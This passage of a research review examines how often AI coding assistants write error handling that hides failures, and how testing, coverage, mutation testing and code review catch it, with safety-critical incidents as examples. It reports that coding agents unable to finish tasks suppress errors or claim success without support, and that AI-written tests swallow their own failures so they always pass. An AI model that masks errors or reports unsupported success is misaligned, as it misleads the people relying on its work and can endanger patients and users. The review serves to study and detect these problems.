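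That percentage can't be compared directly with the 41,374, because de Pádua and Shang divided generic handlers by all handlers, while Liu and colleagues did not count the narrow ones. The assistants' share would equal the human share if the AI commits added about 130,000 handlers in total, and would be higher if they added fewer. The comparison would also be between different programming languages.

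A better comparison uses functions that both people and models wrote. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, took functions from open-source projects, gave three models the description and first line of each, and analysed all the versions. A longer version, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), adds C and covers 787,562 functions.

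In Java, the human code did worse than the models' code on generic catches. The analyser PMD flagged 9,749 of them in 221,795 human functions, which put them among the five most frequent findings. They were not in the top five for any model, so each model's count can be no higher than that of its fifth most frequent finding, which allows a rough comparison.

| Author of the Java code | Generic catches per 100 functions | Average lines per function | Generic catches per 1,000 lines |
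|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.4 | 14.1 | 3.1 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Under 3.4 | 9.0 | Under 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | Under 4.3 | 7.6 | Under 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Under 3.0 | 6.8 | Under 4.3 |

All three models wrote fewer generic catches per function than people did. But their functions were also much shorter, and after adjusting for length, the upper bounds are too high to show whether models or people wrote more. Improta and colleagues think the generated functions are short partly because they leave out error handling and validation, which would also reduce the number of generic catches.

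PMD flagged about 14,000 calls to `printStackTrace()` in DeepSeek-Coder's Java, compared with fewer than 10,000 in the human code. The call prints the details of an exception. Programs often do this in a handler and then carry on, which SEI CERT's Java rule treats as suppressing the error. A count of broad handlers would miss any of these handlers that catch only one specific type of exception.

In C, ignoring a return value can mask a failure. The analyser Clang-Tidy found 17,010 unchecked return values from library functions in DeepSeek-Coder's C code. The human code and the other two models in the comparison, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen2.5-Coder, each had at most 7,583. The human functions were nearly four times as long as DeepSeek-Coder's, so DeepSeek-Coder's rate per line was at least eight times the human rate. On this measure, the choice of model mattered more than whether a person or an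 AI wrote the code.

The Python evidence suggests the opposite of the Java evidence, though the comparison is rough. Broad handlers were not among Pylint's five most frequent findings for people or for any of the three models, so the human code must have had at most about 10,000 of them, compared with 27,000 unused arguments. In the AI commits that Liu and colleagues examined, broad handlers outnumbered unused arguments by 1.7 to 1. Relative to unused arguments, the recent assistants wrote more than four times as many broad handlers as the people did.

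This calculation assumes that Improta and colleagues kept the relevant Pylint checks when they dropped those for style, documentation and security. It also compares different kinds of code. The human code consists of individual, documented functions from open-source projects, while the AI commits change whole programs with more files and network connections that can fail. The older models wrote at most about 0.2 broad handlers per unused argument, compared with 1.7 for the recent assistants. Newer models may therefore write broad handlers more readily, as Twiss's small test suggested, or coding agents may work more often on code where something can go wrong.

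Newer models write code in a different style from older ones. Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, on 600 tasks chosen because several earlier models had produced similar defects on them. Its functions were almost as long as the human ones in Python and Java, and about four-fifths as long in C. The analysers found 933 defects in its code and 947 in the human code. The published results don't give a separate figure for exception handling, but they suggest that older models' short functions are a poor guide to what current models write.

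### Human and AI code from the same projects

*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the comparison that Liu and colleagues avoided. Mao and colleagues looked for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and worked out which function or file each comment referred to. They matched that code with code of similar size in the same language and repository, written before the repository's first known use of AI. The date cutoff reduces the risk of unlabelled AI code in the human group. The matched set has 36,855 AI-written functions and similar units, along with 7,471 whole files.

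The analyser CodeQL raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code. However, two types related to exceptions made up a larger share of the alerts in the AI code than in the human code: CWE-390, for errors that code detects but ignores, and CWE-248, for exceptions that nothing catches.

CWE-390's larger share of alerts in the AI code doesn't necessarily mean a higher rate, because the AI code had fewer alerts in total. The share would have to be at least 35% larger for the AI code to have more of these alerts per line. CWE-390 also fits empty handlers better than handlers that return an invented value, so the alert counts for both groups could omit the most dangerous masking code.

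The increase in uncaught exceptions better matches the complaint that assistants check too little. *ProjDevBench* (2026), a test in which agents build whole programs, reports a similar problem in C++, where agents handled the obvious error paths but overlooked exceptions during normal operation. Both kinds of alert took up a larger share, which fits the earlier suggestion that assistants can make both mistakes.

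The sample used by Mao and colleagues has its own bias, because it contains code that people had already selected and often edited. Developers who credit ChatGPT in a comment may also review its code more carefully than those who don't. The results describe the code that ends up in repositories, which is what matters to users of the software, but they may understate how often an assistant's first draft masks a failure.

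User reports can't show the rate either, because people seldom file a report when an agent handles an error properly, and they can't report a masked failure they haven't noticed. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) confirmed 547 safety failures among 16,586 GitHub issues about AI coding tools and rated the severity of 326 as high or critical. They say that agents that can't complete a task often suppress errors or claim success without support.

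### A measurement that would settle it

The best-supported rate is for Python, at about 14 broad handlers per 100 AI-labelled commits in fairly popular public repositories up to early 2026. The rate of masked failures is unknown. For Java and C, comparisons between assistants and people mostly involve models released between 2023 and 2025, and the results differ by model and by pattern. There is good evidence that assistants write many broad handlers in Python. It is plausible but unproven that recent assistants mask more failures than people do.

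Researchers could narrow the gap inexpensively with existing data. They could draw 400 broad handlers at random from the dataset Liu and colleagues published and match them with 400 that humans wrote in the same repositories before AI arrived, as Mao and colleagues did. Reviewers who don't know who wrote each handler would then judge whether a caller, an operator or a monitor could learn of the error. With 400 handlers per group, the margin of error on each share would be about five percentage points. This would estimate s in the formula above for both groups, but it would miss all masking code that has no broad handler.

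Running the code would cover both. Experienced programmers and current assistants would receive the same specifications, for programs that depend on things that can fail, such as a sensor, a disk or a patient's settings. A test program would then cause each failure deliberately and record what happened. If f is the number of failures it caused and h the number after which the program gave no sign that anything was wrong, then

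masking rate = h / f

This measure counts an empty handler, an invented reading and a dictionary default of 50 as masking. It doesn't penalise a broad handler that sounds an alarm. A visible crash counts as a reported failure, so an assistant that writes too few checks wouldn't automatically score like one that masks failures. The rate is per failure, so it doesn't depend on function length or the number of commits.

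Such a study would need to be much larger than Twiss's. If people mask 10% of failures and assistants mask 15%, researchers would need about 690 failures in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more in practice, because a programmer or model that masks one failure in a program is likely to mask the next one too.

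## Whether testing and code review uncover masked failures

Ordinary tests often miss masked failures, because most tests never cause an error and the rest may check only that the program keeps running. Tests that cause a specific fault and compare the program's response with a written requirement are much better at finding them.

### Failures in five data systems

The best-known evidence predates AI assistants. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied five programs that store or process data across many computers: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. They randomly sampled 198 failures from the serious problems users had reported since 2010 and traced each from the first fault to what the user saw. They classed 48 as catastrophic because all or most users lost normal access to the system or their data.

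In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software detected and signalled a non-fatal error but then handled it incorrectly, compared with only 25% of the other failures. The developers had failed to check for an error in just one case.

| What was wrong with the error handling | Share of the 48 catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| It ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
| It caught too many kinds of error and shut down the whole system | 8% |
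| It contained an unfinished "TODO" | 2% |
| It was wrong in a way specific to the system, and failed whenever it ran | 23% |
| It was wrong in situations the developers had not foreseen | 34% |
| Nothing, because the cause lay elsewhere | 8% |

Yuan and colleagues add up the first four rows and conclude that "simple testing of error handling code" could have caught the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures. This often-quoted figure combines two ways of finding a fault. In the 23%, the handler always fails when it runs, so a test only has to run it. A handler that ignores an error will usually pass such a test. The researchers count those handlers as easy to find because a tool or a reviewer can recognise them without understanding the system. The study is therefore stronger evidence for inspecting code than for running it when the aim is to find masking handlers.

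When a table grows too large, HBase splits a section of it in two. In one of the HBase failures, it removed the record of the old section, the split failed, and the handler logged "split failed" and carried on, so the data were lost. A test that forced the exception and checked only that HBase was still running would have passed, because it also needed to check whether the data were still there.

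Like other collections of user reports, the sample leaves out masked failures that nobody noticed. Even logged errors can be easy to miss. Of all the failures, 76% printed an explicit error message, but the median failure that the team reproduced printed 824 log messages.

### How much of an agent's error handling the tests run

*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests from five coding agents. Of those that changed program code, 50.4% changed no tests. The team was able to measure structural coverage, which records the statements, branches or conditions that tests have exercised, for 1,664 merged pull requests in Python and 213 in Java. The table gives the share of added lines that were not run by any test, including both the project's existing tests and those the agent wrote.

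| Type of line | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | 63.1% | 16.1% |
| `if` | 62.5% | 13.3% |
| Method call | 73.6% | 36.7% |
| Return | 71.4% | 39.8% |
| Statement that raises an exception | 82.3% | 67.5% |
| Try-catch | 81.0% | 86.0% |

The gap between error handling and ordinary code is largest in Java, but the 86.0% figure comes from only 43 lines. The Python figure comes from 1,356 lines and is much more reliable. The gap is smaller in Python, mainly because the tests ran so little of the Python code. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the project's existing tests ran none of the lines that the agent had changed. The team labelled each line by its innermost construct, so a `return 0` inside a handler probably counts as a return rather than as error handling.

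The study did not compare agents with people, but people also undertest error handlers. *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (Lima, Rocha et al., 2021) measured test coverage in 27 Java libraries that people had maintained for more than a decade. In the median library, the tests ran 82% of all instructions but only about 45% of those inside catch blocks. That is still far more than the 14% of try-catch lines that tests ran in the agents' Java code. But mature libraries have had years to accumulate tests, so the difference is weak evidence that agents test handlers less than people do.

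### One test and twenty faults

Even full test coverage would not show that a program handles errors properly. This version of the earlier dose calculation also reads the sensor inside its catch-all.

```python
def next_dose(sensor, settings):
    try:
        glucose = sensor.query(timeout=5)
        dose = (glucose - settings["target"]) / settings["sensitivity"]
        return max(0, dose)
    except Exception:
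        return 0
```

Two tests are enough to give the code 100% statement and branch coverage. The first supplies a reading of 250 and expects 2.8 units. The second makes the sensor time out and expects 0. Together they run every statement and leave the `try` block both normally and through an exception.

Many other faults lead to the same `return 0`. The sensor may be disconnected, expired or still warming up, or it may return the text "LOW" instead of a number. Either setting may be missing or stored as text, the sensitivity may be zero, or a programmer may have misspelled a name. If there are twenty such faults, the second test has tried only one, and no coverage measure requires another test. But the faults need different responses. The patient can replace an expired sensor, a clinician needs to supply a missing sensitivity, and developers should fix a misspelled name before release.

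If twenty faults each have their own handler, full coverage takes twenty tests of error handling instead of the one needed for a catch-all. A coverage target therefore makes catch-alls slightly more attractive to both people and AI agents.

The second test also expects the wrong answer, 0, which its author may have taken from the code, perhaps because the same assistant wrote both. The test passes while the function masks the timeout, and it will fail if someone later makes the function report it.

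Some masking code needs even less testing to reach full coverage. If the function used `settings.get("sensitivity", 50)`, a single test with the setting present would cover the whole line, because the default is neither a separate statement nor a branch. Coverage results also depend on the tool. JaCoCo, a widely used coverage tool for Java, does not count the jump from a `try` block to its handler as a branch. A test suite can therefore reach 100% branch coverage without causing an exception, although JaCoCo's instruction count would show that the handler never ran. Lima and colleagues counted these jumps separately and found that tests exercised only 18% to 47% of them in the middle half of the libraries they studied.

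### What MC/DC adds

Regulators expect tests of the most critical avionics code to achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). *Efficient Test Data Generation for MC/DC with OCL and Search* (2024) quotes the original definition of MC/DC, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision independently and correctly affects the outcome. For the decision "X and Y", three of the four combinations of truth values are enough: both true, only X false, and only Y false.

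The well-designed insulin controller described at the start makes such a decision when it gives a correction dose only if the reading's status is "OK" and the reading is recent. MC/DC requires a test in which both conditions hold, one in which the status is not "OK", and one in which the status is "OK" but the reading is old. The first two tests would be enough for plain branch coverage, but they don't test what happens when a sensor promptly returns old data.

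However, MC/DC applies only to conditions in the code. `next_dose` has none, so MC/DC requires no further tests of it. If an assistant omits the check on the reading's age, there is no condition to test either, so MC/DC can miss both of the defects that people complain about in AI-written code. A C program might check for errors with `if (status != 0)`. That is one condition, and one zero and one non-zero status satisfy MC/DC, even if the driver can return twenty error codes.

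*EQ-Robin* (2025), a paper on generating MC/DC tests, notes that meeting the criterion may be insufficient when a condition's effect cannot be observed, and that researchers have proposed a stricter version, Observable MC/DC. Masking handlers create this problem. If a patient's glucose is 90, `next_dose` returns 0 whether the sensor is working or dead, so a test that compares only the dose cannot distinguish the two cases.

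*Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (2025) describes support for "masking MC/DC", which GCC gained in 2024. "Masking" there means that one condition in a decision hides the effect of another, not that code hides a failure.

Coverage still helps find handlers that nobody asked for. In avionics, engineers write tests from the requirements first and then use coverage to find code those tests did not run. An assistant's unrequested `return 0` would show up as a coverage gap, and somebody would have to explain it. That benefit disappears if a person or an agent closes the gap by reading the handler and writing a test that expects 0.

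### Mutation testing and fault injection

Mutation testing checks a program's tests by introducing small deliberate faults, called mutants, into the program and counting how many cause a test to fail. *Goal-Oriented Mutation Testing with Focal Methods* (2018) cites case studies of safety-critical systems in which mutation testing was effective where coverage analysis and manual inspection had failed, but adds that companies rarely use it.

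For `next_dose`, a mutation testing tool might change `return 0` to `return 1`. The suite above would fail on this mutant, whereas a suite that ran the handler without checking the result would still pass. Mutation testing takes the program's current behaviour as correct and measures whether the tests detect changes to it, so it would not reveal that the original 0 was already wrong. A more revealing mutant narrows the handler to `except TimeoutError`. Both tests still pass, which shows that they try none of the other nineteen faults.

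A tool can also insert a masking catch-all handler into code that reports its errors properly, then check whether any test fails. Lima and colleagues included this change among the seven kinds they used to create mutants, which are deliberately altered versions of a program. The libraries' tests detected 68% of all 12,331 mutants. They did somewhat better on the roughly 80 mutants with inserted catch-alls, which came from 25 of the libraries, detecting about four in five. Good tests can therefore detect a masking handler added to working code, a change that coding agents often make. Detection rates were much lower where tests rarely exercised the handlers. In DBCP, a library that manages database connections, tests ran 3% of the instructions in catch blocks and detected 30% of the mutants.

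*Data-driven Mutation Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) altered the data that a system's components exchange, which is closer to what a failing sensor does. For the attitude control software of the satellite ESAIL, the existing tests exercised only 74% of the planned alterations and failed to detect some of those. The paper reports that a lack of test inputs did not explain the undetected alterations, so it is more likely that the tests did not check the outputs closely enough.

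Fault injection, by contrast, leaves the program unchanged. A tester could unplug the sensor, delete the sensitivity and work through the rest of the twenty faults. The pass criterion then matters more than the number of faults. If the program only has to keep running, `next_dose` passes every time, and a version that raised an error would look worse. If the tester compares the response with a requirement, such as the earlier one that a missing reading must produce the status INVALID and then an alarm, `next_dose` fails at the first timeout. The robustness tests required by safety standards make this comparison, provided that somebody has written the requirement.

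| Method | What it measures | Result for `next_dose` |
|---|---|---|
| Statement and branch coverage | Which code the tests ran | 100% after one normal reading and one timeout |
| MC/DC | Whether each condition affected its decision | Adds no tests, because there are no conditions |
| Mutation testing | Whether the tests notice changes to the code | They notice a change to the 0, but not a narrower handler |
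| Fault injection, program must keep running | Whether an error stops the program | Passes for all twenty faults |
| Fault injection, program must meet a requirement | Whether the response is the specified one | Fails for every fault that a requirement covers |

Fault injection can miss errors that do damage only when the system is already in an unusual state. Hadoop's developers had their own error-injection tool, and Yuan and colleagues think the failures they studied are the ones it missed. Of the 198 failures, 77% needed more than one event to trigger them, usually in a particular order. The researchers suggest starting from each error handler and working backwards to construct a test that reaches it. Unit tests, which run a small part of a program on its own, could reproduce 77% of the failures, which makes this approach more feasible.

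### Tests that hide failures themselves

An assistant that writes tests can put the same masking patterns in them.

```python
def test_reads_glucose():
    try:
        assert read_glucose(sensor) == 250
    except Exception:
        print("sensor not available")
```

In Python, a failed assertion is itself an exception. This test therefore passes whether `read_glucose` returns 250, returns 0 or crashes.

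In *BreakGuard*, Raj, Baudry and Costa (2026) found failure-masking error handling in AI-generated Java tests. They had three models write tests to reveal when a new version of a library breaks a program that uses it. A useful test passes with the old version and fails with the new one. Of 89 real upgrades that had broken a program, tests from the best combination of model and prompt detected 27.

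The researchers then looked at upgrades where every generated test had missed the problem. Most of those tests, 1,656 of 2,111, never loaded the affected part of the library. The researchers read 80 of the remaining 455 by hand.

- In 37, a silent fallback hid the problem. After one upgrade, the logging library SLF4J no longer recognised the program's logging setup and switched to a substitute that discards every message. The tests called the logger, saw no error and passed.
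- In 32, the test either caught the exception itself or called a method that did not reach the broken code. The paper does not give separate figures for these.
- In 11, the test used inputs that worked in both versions.

The masking was in the software under test in the first group, but in the test itself in part of the second. Raj and colleagues say that models frequently wrap library calls in try-catch blocks, and they recommend telling models to let unexpected exceptions fail the test. They used older models, including GPT-4o, and gave each model one attempt without feedback. Feedback would help models fix tests that do not compile, but not tests that wrongly pass, because those report no failure.

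Checks can also stop working without anyone noticing. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs using language models. Wu built it with Claude and protected it with 4,286 unit tests and 827 further checks of its code and configuration. For 67 of those checks, the program looked for the check's code under the wrong field name and ran an empty string instead. Python runs an empty string without raising an error, so all 67 passed for months. Wu's rule was that somebody must test every new check by deliberately breaking what it protects and confirming that the check fails. Wu discovered the fault only because one new check still passed during this test.

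Another incident in the same system is a clear example of a masked failure. An automated tool added a validation step to eight scripts but left out an import the step needed. Python raised an error in all eight, but a handler meant to keep the scripts running caught it. Every script skipped its validation, and the tests still passed.

Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automatic indicator stayed green. People noticed about 70% of them by reading the system's output, for example because a daily digest looked thin. Unit tests found almost none, partly because Wu's selection criteria excluded failures that tests caught early. Wu also concedes that the operator may be unusually attentive. A thin digest is also easier to notice than a glucose reading of 110 that should be 250.

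### The dispute over reading the code

Some programmers no longer read the code their agents write and rely on tests and other constraints instead. In July 2026, Robert C. Martin, the author of the programming book *Clean Code*, posted on X that his strategy was to "not read any of the code written by my agents", because only then could he benefit from their productivity. He said that he instead used unit tests, acceptance tests, coverage, quality metrics and mutation testing, among other checks, and that these gave him very high confidence in the code.

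*Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) quotes the post and notes that Martin has since stepped back from this set of constraints. Seemann, a programmer who writes about software design, first wondered how anyone could know that unread code was correct, but dismissed the question as a reflex. He notes that reading code never caught every bug, and that programmers who write their tests first still forget cases. He sees no inherent barrier to a process in which nobody reads the code, as long as it lets through fewer defects than people do, though he doesn't claim that any process does so yet.

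There is good evidence that people overlook masking handlers. Yuan and colleagues wrote a simple checker, Aspirator, for the first three faults in their table and ran it on nine widely used systems. Although most of these systems already used static analysis, Aspirator found 121 bugs and 379 other doubtful handlers, along with 115 false alarms. Some empty handlers had comments such as "Will never happen", and in that case the developer was wrong. The researchers also ran Aspirator on its own source code and found five empty handlers.

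But the constraints Martin lists are poorly suited to catching masked failures. `next_dose` has full coverage, passes its unit tests and survives most of a mutation test. Its defect is that it doesn't alert anyone when a sensor fails, and a test can reveal that only if somebody thought to require an alarm. A person who reads `except Exception: return 0` can see the problem in seconds without having foreseen any particular fault. Adding fault injection against written requirements would expose many of these defects, at least for the faults that somebody foresaw, but reading the handler is still the easiest way to check for the rest.

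Seemann also raises the problem of liability. If code that nobody has read injures someone, a court cannot punish the language model and will probably hold the person who approved the release responsible.

### What reviewers do with AI-written code

Many AI-written changes get no recorded review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars and found no review for 61.4%. AI tools alone reviewed 58.8% of the rest, so people took part in reviewing about 16% of all the pull requests.

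The comparison within the same repositories does not clearly show that people inspect agents' code less than each other's.

| | Pull requests by agents | Pull requests by people |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Received any review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| A person took part in the review | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Share of human comments that gave an AI agent instructions | 25.9% | 1.6% |

People took part about equally often but behaved differently, and a quarter of their comments on agents' work were commands such as "fix" or "rebase". The rest include detailed criticism as well as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), so the figures don't show how closely anyone read the code. Someone may also have read and merged a change without commenting.

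Other research suggests that reviewing AI-written code takes more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which showed that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were more careful or that the code had more problems.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports how developers cope with the volume of code to review. About a third set aside more time for review, and 30% reviewed only changes in particular areas. They also saw a first pass by AI reviewers as a way to free people for high-level concerns. This division makes sense for most code, but it could leave failure-masking handlers to the AI reviewers. A handler that returns 0 when a sensor fails looks like a low-level detail, but deciding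 who needs to know about the failure requires considering the whole device. More than a third of the developers thought it would help if pull requests documented the author's intent. For error handling, that could be as simple as a sentence stating which failure a handler is for and who finds out about it.

None of these studies planted masking handlers in code and counted how many the reviewers caught, so the detection rate is unknown for both people and AI tools.

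Teams can review code selectively. Dipongkor and colleagues advise reviewers to prioritize error handling because tests so seldom run it. Liu and colleagues found about 14 new broad handlers per 100 commits, which is a manageable number to read, but reading them won't reveal silent defaults in ordinary lookups.

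## Whether the evidence carries over to medical, automotive and infrastructure software

Most measurements so far come from open-source Python, Java and JavaScript. The software that controls a ventilator, a brake or a substation is usually written in C or C++, and sometimes in Ada, and its makers test it more heavily. Code can hide a failure in any of these languages, and human programmers wrote such code in all three sectors, with serious results, long before AI assistants existed. But nobody appears to have measured how often assistants write failure-hiding code for certified products. AI-written code is easier to find in the software around those products, including phone apps, simulators, test scripts and cloud services.

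### What embedded developers report

Embedded software runs inside a device such as a pump or an engine controller. Some of the highest figures for AI use in developing it come from a survey by RunSafe Security, which sells protection for embedded systems. According to Smart Industry's *AI is well out of experimental stages and into embedded operational reality*, 80.5% of respondents used AI tools in embedded development and 83.5% had put AI-generated code into production. RunSafe reported that this code was running in medical devices, cars, industrial control systems and energy infrastructure.

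Oddly, the second figure is higher than the first. Some companies may have received AI-written code from suppliers, or respondents may have understood the two questions differently. The first figure is also broad. According to Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development*, it covers testing and documentation as well as code. "Production" could mean either the code that drives a motor or a web page that displays the motor's temperature.

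Company bans don't reliably stop developers from using AI coding assistants. Black Duck, which sells code-scanning tools, found that a quarter of the organisations in its embedded software survey prohibited these assistants. Of those, 75% admitted that their developers used them anyway, or about 19% of all organisations surveyed. Reviewers at these companies can't give AI-written error handlers extra attention if developers don't disclose which ones they are.

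*Developing a Roadmap to an AI-first Organization* (Kjellberg, Basu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 40 staff of an embedded systems company that employs about 20,000 people. The participants expected agents to take over much of the programming and employees to be valued increasingly for their knowledge of the product. They also feared losing their understanding of their own code. Losing it would make masked failures harder to catch, because a reviewer has to know the product to see who needs to be told about an error.

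### Medical devices

Reports differ on how widely device makers use AI. Qt, which sells tools for building device software, says that manufacturers that ruled out AI-assisted development a year ago now set targets for the share of approved code that AI must generate. This is a supplier's impression of its customers, not a count. A survey for Propel Software, reported by the trade magazine 24x7, found that only 24% of medical device companies used AI in their product processes. The question covered product operations in general, so a company could answer no even if its programmers used an AI assistant.

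A fault in a phone app can stop a working medical device. In February 2024 Tandem Diabetes Care released version 2.7 of the iPhone app for its t:slim X2 insulin pump. The app could crash, and the phone's operating system automatically restarted it. According to FDA, this cycle repeated, and the extra Bluetooth traffic could drain the pump's battery until the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin. By 15 April there were 224 reported injuries. A corrected version came out in March, but Tandem Diabetes Care (2024) acknowledged in August that some customers' pumps were still shutting down early.

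This case shows the risk of a fallback with no limit, though it isn't strictly a masked failure because the app didn't silence an alarm. Restarting a crashed app once is sensible, but after ten restarts the software should have stopped or told the user. Neither the company nor the regulator attributed the app's code to an AI assistant.

A recall of heart monitoring software at the end of 2024 is a clearer example of a silent failure. Patients wore a Philips monitor at home, and software was supposed to send dangerous heart rhythms to technicians, who would alert the patient's doctor. Between July 2022 and July 2024, a configuration problem kept some of these events from reaching the technicians. The monitor had recorded the rhythm and the software had received it, but the doctor got no alert, which would normally mean that the patient was well. The FDA's recall notice listed 109 reported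 injuries and two deaths. The problem began before ChatGPT existed, and nothing links it to AI.

The best-documented medical case is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). One programmer wrote the software in assembly language over several years. Earlier models had hardware interlocks that physically prevented the beam from firing in an unsafe configuration, but the Therac-25 relied on software for much of this protection.

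In the last accident, in Yakima, Washington, the fault was in a variable that determined whether the program checked the position of a turntable. The turntable held the parts that shape and weaken the beam. In simplified C, the logic was:

```c
class3 = class3 + 1;       /* one byte, so 255 + 1 gives 0 */
if (class3 != 0) {
    check_turntable();
}
```

The program ran these steps hundreds of times while the operator set up a treatment. Any nonzero value of the variable meant that the program should check the turntable. But the variable was one byte, which can't hold 256, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the machine could fire with the turntable in the wrong place. The patient received an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86 and died three months later from complications of the overdose.

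The fault was the counter, the error was the zero, and the failure was a beam with nothing in its path to weaken it. Zero meant "no check needed", but the counter also returned to zero when it overflowed, and the program had no way to separate the two cases. The insulin controller had a similar problem, since an invented 0 looked the same as a real one. No handler swallowed an exception here, because the overflow was valid arithmetic for the processor and raised none. The repair was to store a fixed non-zero number instead of counting.

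In an earlier accident in Tyler, Texas, involving a different fault, the machine did report a problem. It stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't usefully explain, and its dose display showed 6 units delivered out of 202. The operator, who was used to frequent harmless stops, pressed the key to proceed, and the patient received a second overdose. An error message that doesn't help the operator understand what went wrong may protect the patient no better than no message at all.

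### Cars

General Motors' chief executive, Mary Barra, told investors on the company's earnings call for the first quarter of 2026 that AI generated nearly 90% of the code written by its autonomy team. Jalopnik's *Almost 90% Of GM's Next-Gen Super Cruise Code Is AI-Generated* (2026) explains that the team is developing a driving system for 2028 that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. GM has begun testing it on roads in California and Michigan, according to InsideEVs. Barra's figure doesn't separate the code that will run in the car from code for simulations, data processing and tests, which autonomy teams also write in large amounts.

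*Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2025) reports that carmakers usually try generated code in a simulator before they put it on the car's hardware. Of the six research projects it lists that generated automotive functions, three produced Python for driving simulators and three aimed at C, one of them through a Simulink model. The measurements of Python code are therefore more relevant to cars than they first appear. If a Python error handler in the simulator replaces a missing radar reading with a plausible distance, a faulty braking function written in C may pass its tests.

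The closest measurement of the C code itself comes from AUMOVIO, a German car parts supplier, and Amazon Web Services, which sells access to AI models. In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) had models write 822 functions that AUMOVIO's engineers had already written for production. Each prompt contained the function's signature and documentation, any linked requirements and a set of coding rules. The researchers counted breaches of those rules with a program that searches for text patterns. The table shows the average number of breaches per function.

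| Author of the code | C | C++ |
|---|---|---|
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.22 | 1.73 |
| Qwen3 32B, trained further on selected AUMOVIO code | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1.63 | 2.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.80 | 2.61 |

On C, every model scored better than the engineers whose code is already in cars. Zinovyeva and colleagues warn against taking this at face value. The models checked pointers and array bounds inside each function and added explicit error returns, which improves their scores in the pattern search. The engineers often left out a check because the calling code had already made it, which a search of one function can't detect. Extra checks also use memory and make a function's maximum running time harder to calculate.

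Li and colleagues found nearly the opposite in Java, where small models left out checks that people had written. The prompts probably explain much of the difference, because they included AUMOVIO's rules for pointer checks, bounds checks and handling error returns, with examples. Assistants can evidently write such checks in automotive C when a prompt specifies them.

The study doesn't show what happens after a check fails. This function is invented, but it does a similar job to one of the study's examples.

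```c
void check_rpm(const Engine *engine, Result *result)
{
    if ((engine == NULL) || (result == NULL)) {
        return;
    }
    if ((engine->rpm < 800U) || (engine->rpm > 6000U)) {
        result->error = RPM_OUT_OF_RANGE;
    }
}
```

The function has the pointer check specified in the rules. But if the calling code sets `result->error` to "no error" beforehand and the engine data are missing, the function returns early without changing that value, and the missing data pass as a healthy engine speed. A pattern search would count this as good code. Without the check, the program might have crashed, and somebody would have noticed the crash.

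Zinovyeva and colleagues didn't compile the functions, run them or check them against their requirements. In a two-week trial, nine AUMOVIO developers used the assistant on their own projects. Six said its code followed the rules always or most of the time, two said sometimes and one said never. The researchers didn't record whether any of that code went into a product.

The evidence on harm from hidden faults in cars again concerns code that people wrote. In January 2022 Tesla recalled about 817,000 cars in the United States because the seat belt chime might not sound when an unbuckled driver started the car. This happened only if something had interrupted the chime on the previous drive and the driver hadn't buckled up afterwards. The software carried that state over to the next drive and treated the reminder as already dealt with. A tester who started the car unbuckled, without an interrupted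 chime on the previous drive, would have heard the chime and passed the feature. A visual warning still appeared, and Tesla knew of no injuries.

In 2016, General Motors recalled about 3.6 million vehicles in the United States because certain driving conditions could make the airbag software start a diagnostic test. While the test ran, the front airbags and seat belt tensioners wouldn't work in a crash. GM linked the fault to one death and three injuries. The test disabled the protection it was supposed to check, at a moment when the driver could do nothing about it.

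### Power grids and industrial systems

There seem to be no published figures on how much utilities use AI to write their control software. The available studies concern their suppliers. Sun and Staron (2026), in *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, interviewed ten senior experts at four companies, one of which makes energy control systems. That company used custom agents to write unit tests and gave all its developers the same written instructions for the AI. Engineers at the other companies wanted people to stay in control, and one said that developers have to rewrite the assistant's code rather than just take it.

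*Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice* (Mersch, Johns and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial of a coding agent at Siemens. From November 2025 to March 2026, 500 of the company's software experts volunteered to use Claude Code in about 20 industrial projects. Six surveys received 405 responses. About 90% of users generated code with it, 57% generated tests or test data, and 51% had high or very high trust in what it produced. The projects used web, cloud and desktop technologies, so they resemble the software in the open-source studies more than the code inside a protective relay. Some users complained of buggy or overcomplicated code, but the surveys didn't cover error handling.

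Ordinary server software can still be critical to a grid. On 14 August 2003 a blackout left about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario without power. A joint US-Canadian task force found that control room operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had lost their alarms almost two hours earlier without knowing it.

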